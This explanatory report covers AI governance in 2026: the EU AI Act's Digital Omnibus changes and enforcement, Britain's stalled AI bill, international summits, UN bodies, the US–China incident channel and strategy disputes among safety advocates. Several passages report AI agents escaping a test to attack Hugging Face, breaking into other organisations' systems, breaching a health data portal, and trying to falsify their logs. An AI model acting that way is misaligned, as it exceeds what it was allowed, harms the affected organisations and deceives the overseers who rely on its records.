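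Parliament adopted the AI part in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The table compares the main proposals with the final text, as described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Proposal | Who wanted it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules | Companies, several governments, the Commission | By 16 months, to 2 December 2027; for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
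| Delay duties on general-purpose models | The companies that wrote in July 2025 | No |
| Link the new dates to the publication of standards | Commission | No; the dates are fixed |
| Stop requiring companies to ensure their staff understand AI | Commission | Softened; companies must take steps to support staff knowledge |
| Lighter paperwork and smaller fines for mid-sized firms | Commission | Yes, for firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets |
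| Ban AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | Legislators | Yes, from 2 December 2026 |

The deadline helps explain both columns. Supporters of delay needed a law by 2 August, or the high-risk duties would have applied without the standards. That gave legislators who disliked parts of the package some bargaining power. A scandal also added to support for the ban on sexual imagery, which the Commission had not proposed. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation of X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool.

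The postponement effectively exempts some products. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date falls under the rules only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool ever having to meet the Act's requirements. The 16-month delay therefore matters most to companies that can launch products before it ends.

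The changes still disappointed some critics of the Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. She is right that most of the high-risk requirements will take effect unchanged in 2027, which gives companies a reason to lobby for another delay.

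### Why the duties on general-purpose models survived

The Omnibus did not change these duties, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. Its official reasons for delaying the high-risk rules were that the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Neither reason applied to general-purpose models by then, because the code existed and the AI Office in Brussels would be the sole enforcer.

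That can't be the full explanation. The code itself was more than two months late and came out only 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission still refused to postpone them. It could do so because the Act already gave developers a year before the Commission could fine them.

The two sets of rules also affect different companies. Banks, insurers, employers and manufacturers in every member state would have had to follow the high-risk rules, and they could complain to their own governments. The strictest duties on general-purpose models apply to a few developers, most of them American. Mistral is the main European exception, and it had already signed the code. National governments had much less reason to push for delaying these duties, which would mostly help OpenAI and Google.

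Fear of frontier AI is a weaker explanation for why the Commission kept its powers. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, after Parliament had adopted the Omnibus, so it cannot have been the reason, though it may have made the Commission keener to use those powers.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual sales. The Commission added 38 people to the office that summer, as KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported.

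The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

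In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, where these incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine under these rules.

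A case against either company would raise the difficult question of whether the Act covers models still being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but would apply them once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. This broad reading could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem more directly by requiring large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

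Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so even a small fine could start a trade dispute. Advocates of enforcement worry that the EU will enforce the Act too weakly. Three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in a November letter to use every power in the Act. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers say about themselves.

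The Commission has moved faster on sexual imagery, where it has more public support and a clearer rule. On 2 December, the first day of the ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, it used its separate powers over large platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

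### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. In early 2025 they reportedly did so to align with the new Trump administration. Later that year the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, preferred a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting for another parliamentary session.

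By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing that Britain hardly needed an AI bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model.

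Narayan's legal argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS whom Breese quotes, said that Narayan was overstating the law, because copyright owners' right to sue a developer who trains on their work without permission is not a prohibition on training. Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training a model on its pictures, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Training abroad also undermines Narayan's broader point, since British people and companies use models trained in the United States, and a shortage of British data centres does not protect them from those models.

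Britain has unusual expertise in its AI Security Institute, which the previous government set up in 2023 around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American equivalent, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But it can test a model only if the developer agrees.

### ControlAI and the signatures

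ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, lobbied members of parliament one at a time instead of going through party leaders. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 lawmakers. About a third sat in the House of Commons (MPs), about a third in the House of Lords (peers), and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

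In September 2026 the group published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The lower number does not mean that the campaign was shrinking, because supporting a ban is a bigger commitment than supporting binding rules.

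The bill they supported came from Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher. He had introduced it three days earlier under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law. Such bills very rarely become law without government help, because the government decides what the Commons debates on most days. Backbenchers' bills compete for a few Fridays, when opponents can talk until time runs out. Sobel's bill was due for its next debate on Friday 13 November, but the government had already said the bill was not the right approach.

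Seventy signatures are also far from a majority. Labour won the 2024 election with a majority of 174, so about 90 of its MPs would have to vote with every opposition party to defeat the government. The letter's signatories came from several parties and both chambers, and signing did not commit any of them to rebel.

Parliament's committees have made more detailed proposals than the letter did. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for an AI safety and security bill in the next session. Seven of that committee's 11 members are Labour MPs. The committee wants a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, with powers to demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and block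 a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The proposal is stricter than any of the American state laws, none of which lets an official stop a release.

Committees can't pass laws either. Members who want a vote can try to amend a bill the government has already introduced, a tactic similar to the American use of must-pass bills. Peers tried this with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments to give the AI Security Institute legal powers, and John Birt proposed a single cyber regulator. The government rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

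### What moved the prime minister

Burnham changed his position in late November. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. He called for human control, openness about risks, the use of AI for good and independent checks on developers. He also set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI.

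He credits the institute, conversations with other leaders, and the companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. He also cited a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that was carried out with AI tools. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also credits the attack and the institute's letter.

ControlAI can claim some influence on Burnham's approach. Its September letter asked him to seek an agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, and later that month he promised to put AI at the centre of it. But he may also have had other reasons, since several AI incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic were in the news at the time, and Britain needed a theme for its presidency. Britain did not enact the ban that was the letter's main request.

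Signatures probably work best before a government decides what to do. They show ministers that a policy has respectable supporters in several parties, and they give backbenchers a reason to raise it in committee. They do little to force a government to act, because ministers can agree with the concern and choose a remedy that needs no vote. Burnham's plans in November relied on an international agreement and voluntary cooperation from developers. Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, questioned whether developers would cooperate. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

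By convention, ministers reply to a select committee within two months, so they are due to say by about 18 January 2027 whether they accept Byrne's request for a bill.

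## International summits, the United Nations and US–China talks

Since 2023, governments have negotiated over AI at a series of summits, at the United Nations and in direct talks between the United States and China. They have signed several declarations and created a UN scientific panel. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but no treaty yet limits frontier AI.

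### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 because he wanted Britain to become a centre for AI safety. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm by accident or through misuse. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. The participants also backed a scientific report on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

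Bengio's team published full reports in 2025 and 2026. The promise on testing has been kept less fully. Developers have given Britain's AI Security Institute early access to several models, but only voluntarily.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each framework was to state the level of risk at which the company would stop developing or releasing a model it could not make safer. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also signed a statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

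By the Paris summit in February 2025, most of the leading American developers had published a framework. xAI had only a draft, and several other companies had nothing. Governments had not agreed on shared thresholds either, and France, the new host, had other priorities. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that the country could compete in AI and announced €109 billion of planned private investment. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

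The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's text, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the fourth summit in Delhi in February 2026. He wanted to secure a larger share of AI's benefits for developing countries and to persuade companies to build in India. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mostly with access and economic growth, so the Trump administration could sign it without accepting any limit on American companies. Several developers separately promised to share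 data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

The summits' emphasis changed partly because different governments attended. Most of those in Delhi had no frontier developer to regulate and had more urgent uses for AI in schools, farming and health care. The American administration had also changed. Biden's officials had supported safety testing at Bletchley and Seoul, but Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

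Hosts also had more to gain from investment than from safety. Indian officials announced pledges worth more than $200 billion around the Delhi summit. Some of that money would have come anyway, since companies often save announcements for events where they can appear with a head of government. Such announcements still help politicians at home, whereas a shared risk threshold gives them nothing tangible to show voters. Sunak's gain, the AI Security Institute, was less visible than investment pledges but may last longer.

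### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise research on AI's risks and benefits in a report that may inform policy but may not recommend it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers can discuss the panel's reports. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

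The agreement had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two years earlier, the United States had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus.

The panel cannot regulate anybody, so its powers don't easily explain the American objection. The administration may fear that the panel's findings would become the basis for later rules, as reports on climate science did for climate agreements. It may also object to any UN role on principle. The 117 votes for the panel did not give it access to the models that American companies keep private, and those companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier risks.

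In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. Unlike the General Assembly, the council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state, but a resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either can block a resolution on AI. The briefing did not commit the council to anything, but it let the two chief executives present their warnings to governments that, unlike Congress, cannot summon them.

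### China's proposals

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping published a Global AI Governance Initiative. He called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological barriers to hold others back. In July 2025, three days after Trump published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xinhua (2026) reported that in September 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated the call for a central UN role and said China would also keep talking to the United States.

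Chinese officials say they want fair rules and wider access to AI, but China also has its own interests in the outcome. American chip controls are the clearest example of the barriers Xi opposes, and the United States has fewer reliable allies in the General Assembly than in the small groups of rich countries where it prefers to negotiate. An organisation based in Shanghai could also help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

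Developing countries have welcomed China's proposals when they concerned training and access. In July 2024, more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. The Trump administration has since rejected global governance of AI altogether.

Sada El-Balad, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers jointly backed international rules on military AI and a role for the UN in writing them. The Dutch minister, Tom Berendsen, also wanted to continue talks with China on export controls, and opposed a bill in Congress that would tighten limits on sales of chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has its own reason to oppose the bill, because ASML, which makes these machines, is based there.

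China has been more willing to endorse rules for military AI in general than to sign specific ones. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed guidelines on military AI at a meeting in Seoul, but China declined to join them. At a similar meeting in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

### The September agreement between Washington and Beijing

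American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but held no second round. They discussed it again in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides.

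A few days later, Trump received Xi at the White House. The two governments then published similar accounts of what they had agreed, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November".

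The two governments disagreed more openly about the name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese text used "AI", and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). The disagreement does not affect the channel in practice, but it is a reason to check American claims about what Xi accepted against the Chinese text.

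Neither government explained which incidents it would report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggested that one trigger for a report could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

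Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an agent did the same to a Chinese portal and damaged nothing, Triolo's threshold would require a warning and Chan's probably would not. A low threshold produces more warnings, and each one gives a rival information about what a company's models can do, but with a high threshold, officials might not speak to each other until a crisis is under way.

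Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a way to learn about incidents from its own companies. Federal law still doesn't require American developers to report them, so Bessent's staff could learn of an incident from a newspaper, after the Chinese government already knew about it.

A warning must also be believable. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack, but a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident. To be believed, officials might have to hand over logs of what the agent did. Companies and intelligence agencies would resist that, and the logs may not be conclusive, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs.

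Either government can decline a call even when the line works. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it has senior officials and regular meetings, but trade disputes could disrupt it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### The November meetings

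Bessent set out his aims for the next round on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the talks should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) likewise thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

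Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). That account mentioned no limits on military systems.

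The two accounts are compatible, but Bessent's describes a much more specific promise. Xi had agreed with Biden in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, while Bessent described an agreement covering all major military operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could satisfy such an agreement by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. A general who approves a plan and then lets software choose 500 targets has taken part in the decision in one sense, but neither government has said whether that would be enough.

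Trump supported the talks but not shared rules. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. VOA describes him as unwilling to share the country's technological lead with China. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that "we have to be careful". An incident channel fits this position because it only requires each side to call the other when something goes wrong, without limiting how fast either develops AI.

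It is uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. As of early December, there seems to have been no public confirmation that they met. American officials could argue that the Shenzhen summit met the deadline, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. That would be a modest result, because an hour-long meeting between two presidents on trade, Iran and Taiwan leaves little time to compare test methods.

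The dispute over chips was getting worse in the same weeks. China objected to the mid-November US rule on renting computing power, and on 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can be used for hacking. If it adopts them, each country will restrict the AI exports it considers most dangerous, without any agreement between the two.

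Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the chip licences, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would hold it in its current position. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a realistic goal is for each country to explain how it judges the risks and what it can do at home. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

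### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries use models that American or Chinese companies built. These countries can regulate how people use the models but have little say in how developers train them. An accident could still affect these countries, as Australia's health portal shows.

One response is to press for global rules. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. Such rules would place few burdens on a country without a frontier developer and would protect it from risks it can't control alone. These countries also hold a majority at the UN. But a treaty would bind developers only if the United States and China joined, and the vote on the scientific panel showed that even a large majority can do little about an American refusal.

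Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow, argues instead that such countries should first secure access to frontier AI and build their own capacity. The events of June 2026 support his argument. When the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a foreign hospital or bank that depended on the model had no representation in Congress and no obvious court in which to object. A country with a supply contract, computers to run other models and engineers who could switch between them would have suffered less.

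A smaller country could build AI capacity by paying for data centres that run other people's models, and for staff who can test the models and defend public networks against them. It would not need a national rival to GPT, which few governments could afford and which might be out of date on release. Some countries also have assets to trade, such as ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and land and electricity elsewhere.

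Supporters of Leicht's approach should admit that a government that depends on Washington's goodwill for access will hesitate to criticise American developers or to vote against the United States at the UN. Access also does not protect anyone from a model that escapes its developer's control, so even a country with excellent terms from OpenAI could lose its power grid to an OpenAI agent.

Leicht still has the better case on what to do first. A government can negotiate access and hire engineers without waiting for other countries to agree to a treaty, and engineers who understand the models would make it a more useful participant if serious negotiations began. Britain is an example, since other governments and companies want its institute's test results. The EU can set some rules itself because developers will accept them to reach its 450 million customers. A country of five million people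 cannot do that alone, though it can copy EU rules or vote for a UN resolution while it works on access.

### Which promises anyone could check

The table compares the main commitments by what an outsider could verify and what would happen to someone who broke them.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release (Bletchley, 2023) | Little, unless the developer or the testers publish | None |
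| Company safety frameworks (Seoul, 2024) | Whether each company published one on time | Bad publicity at first; now penalties under some laws |
| Paris statement and Delhi declaration (2025–26) | Very little, because they contain few specific duties | None |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | Whether officials meet, but not which incidents they keep quiet about | None announced |
| People involved in military decisions (2026) | Nothing so far | None announced |

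The Seoul promise was the easiest to check because it specified the companies, the document and the date. In February 2025, anyone could see that xAI had published only a draft. Public scrutiny embarrassed a few companies but did not oblige them to follow what they had written. California's SB 53 later imposed that obligation on large developers. The summit may have made the law easier to pass, because developers had less reason to fight a duty that most of them had already accepted in Seoul.

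A treaty could in principle do the same for governments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened one on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under Biden. The treaty legally binds countries that ratify it, but it exempts national security and lets each government choose how to apply it to private companies. It would therefore not stop a frontier developer from doing anything its own government allows.

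The military promise would be the hardest to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could quickly change the software. Limits on training would be easier to check because the United States and China could count the chips in each other's data centres, though neither has proposed giving the other access.

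## The dispute among advocates over strategy

Safety advocates disagree about whether to build a mass movement, which allies to accept and how to spend the money that AI developers' employees are likely to give. Accelerationists disagree about whether to fight every rule or accept some.

### A mass movement or work with officials

Many safety advocates work as insiders, publishing research, advising officials and negotiating over the wording of bills. Others want to organise the public so that it can reward or punish politicians. PauseAI, a group founded in 2023, holds protests and campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful models.

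In September 2025 Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that other causes would capture an AI safety movement. He doubts that many people will join over complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies. The policies that would reduce catastrophic risk also keep changing with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, its demand would already be unworkable.

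Members of a movement often treat a new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can cite the number of deaths to justify moving from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe going down. Leicht therefore expects the members' original worries to take over, and politicians to respond with laws that do little about frontier AI.

He also thinks a movement would damage support that safety advocates already have. Senators took the opposition to the 2025 moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous. If safety donors had paid to organise it, accelerationists could have called it artificial, and might then have dismissed genuine opposition as artificial too.

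Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, had made the opposite case in *The case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023), arguing that public campaigning was neglected and would complement the insiders' work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that advocates may not get what they want without a broader base. Officials take a greater risk when they ignore organised voters than when they ignore an expert's advice.

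The history of the state laws supports this reply. Insiders helped write strong bills in California and New York, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's cut the penalties in the other by 90 per cent. Both governors had more reason to worry about employers than about the few voters who then cared about frontier AI. Outdated demands also occur outside movements. The EU's AI Act still relies on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Leicht cites as a demand that has aged badly.

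PauseAI has also run at least one campaign that other causes did not take over. In 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released a model without the safety information that PauseAI believed the company had promised at the Seoul summit. Sixty British parliamentarians then signed an open letter with the same complaint. But PauseAI is small and its members already agree about AI risk, so Leicht could still be right about a mass movement.

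The best-known study of public influence gives some support to advocates who want to organise. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the federal government did over the next four years. Once they accounted for the preferences of wealthy people and interest groups, the average citizen's preference had almost no separate effect. Even when about 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

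This suggests that safety advocates can't rely on favourable polls alone. The comparison with AI is imperfect. The study covers 1981 to 2002, and critics point out that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Wealthy donors and companies are also on both sides of the debate over AI.

Leicht's best evidence is the anger over data centres, which is the nearest thing to a mass movement on AI so far and has mostly produced rules on electricity and land. His opponents are still right that insiders need public pressure. Campaigners could reduce the risk of capture by asking for something voters can understand and legislators can enact, such as an independent audit of every frontier developer.

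### A very broad alliance: the Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

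The alliance could be this broad because its signers gave up little and settled almost nothing. The statement did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, how governments would find a secret project, or whether federal law should override state laws. Bannon and Rice could both sign without discussing these questions, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would support the same bill.

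The statement made a ban harder to dismiss as a fringe demand. By late 2026 members of Congress and the British Parliament had proposed bans, though that year's AI incidents may have done more than the statement to prompt those bills.

### Whether radicals help or harm moderates

Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, as long as the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do this in AI safety, where a movement and the established policy groups would probably share donors.

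Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, which was radical in some versions and not in others. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked less radical by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. PauseAI's demand is radical but its protests are generally lawful, so on this evidence it may do little to make other safety groups look moderate.

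In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. They found no change in support for climate policies.

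Both results depend on people seeing the two groups as separate. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, while few American voters could name an AI safety organisation. A voter who sees a disruptive protest against AI may associate it with everyone who talks about AI safety.

Violence makes this problem worse. Before the midterms, three suspects allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home in two incidents within days of each other, according to TechYes. Some people on social media suggested that the attacks were justified. Campaign groups condemned the violence. Doing so was right in itself, and it also helps voters distinguish the groups from the attackers.

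Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the 1960s, gives a reason to expect violent protest to harm its cause. Wasow compared voting across counties and found that nearby nonviolent protests were associated with gains for the Democrats, the party more favourable to civil rights. To isolate the effect of violence, he used rainfall in April 1968, which kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans.

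Two attacks on one executive's house are much smaller than the unrest of 1968, so the estimates from that period don't apply here, though the direction of the effect might be the same. It is hard to tell how the attacks affected the campaigners' standing. Voters still distrusted AI in November, but they could also have distrusted the people protesting against it.

### Allies with other causes

Unions and child-safety groups have members in every state and demands that voters already understand, both of which safety advocates lack. Their alliance with these groups helped defeat the moratorium. Leicht objects that the alliance is far better at blocking bills than at agreeing on one, and his main example is the refusal of the June 2026 bargain.

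The essay *We are fighting a shared battle* makes a more principled case for alliance. It argues that people who fear discrimination and people who fear extinction face danger from the same few companies, so they should build power against those companies together. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* adds that some advocates should go to union meetings, churches and town halls, and work with groups such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. That might bring in many people, but a bill needs the votes of at least four Republican senators in the new Congress, and they would be wary of a coalition that protests against their party's president.

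Some of the proposed allies are wary too. In *The siren song of AI safety*, Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, urges people who work on present harms to resist the "AI safety" label. He fears a bureaucracy of technical audits that leaves companies free to keep collecting everyone's data. His suspicion has some basis, since both the EU's code of practice and the June draft in the House gave catastrophic risks more attention than discrimination.

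Opponents of data centres are the allies whose support is hardest to predict. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent to voters both the fear of being replaced by AI and rising energy prices. If he is right, those voters might also support rules on frontier models. But few opponents in the August survey mentioned AI itself, and residents who have kept a data centre out of their town may then lose interest.

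Leicht prefers separate organisations that each speak for one group. His example is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with a campaign against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. He also wants advocates to build frontier safety into their allies' demands. For child safety, he suggests testing models for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as checking users' ages. A developer that learned to measure deception in a chatbot for teenagers might use the same methods on its most powerful models.

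A clause that gives each side something it wants is a better basis for an alliance than a shared enemy. This approach works best for child safety, an issue that also attracts Republicans. It is harder to see what clause would serve both a town worried about its water supply and a researcher worried about losing control of AI.

### One large fund or many

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and some of its employees will be able to make large political donations. Before the listing, Leicht argued in *The Flood* that safety advocates were not ready for this money, because only a few organisations could spend it and most of them had bet on the same tactics. He wants separate funds with different messages and leaders.

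He argues that no single organisation can speak to every politician. In the 2028 presidential primaries, a Republican outsider might listen to a safety donor but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes the technology industry might accept a narrow safety rule but avoid the usual supporters of regulation. A left-wing populist would refuse to deal with a group tied to an AI company.

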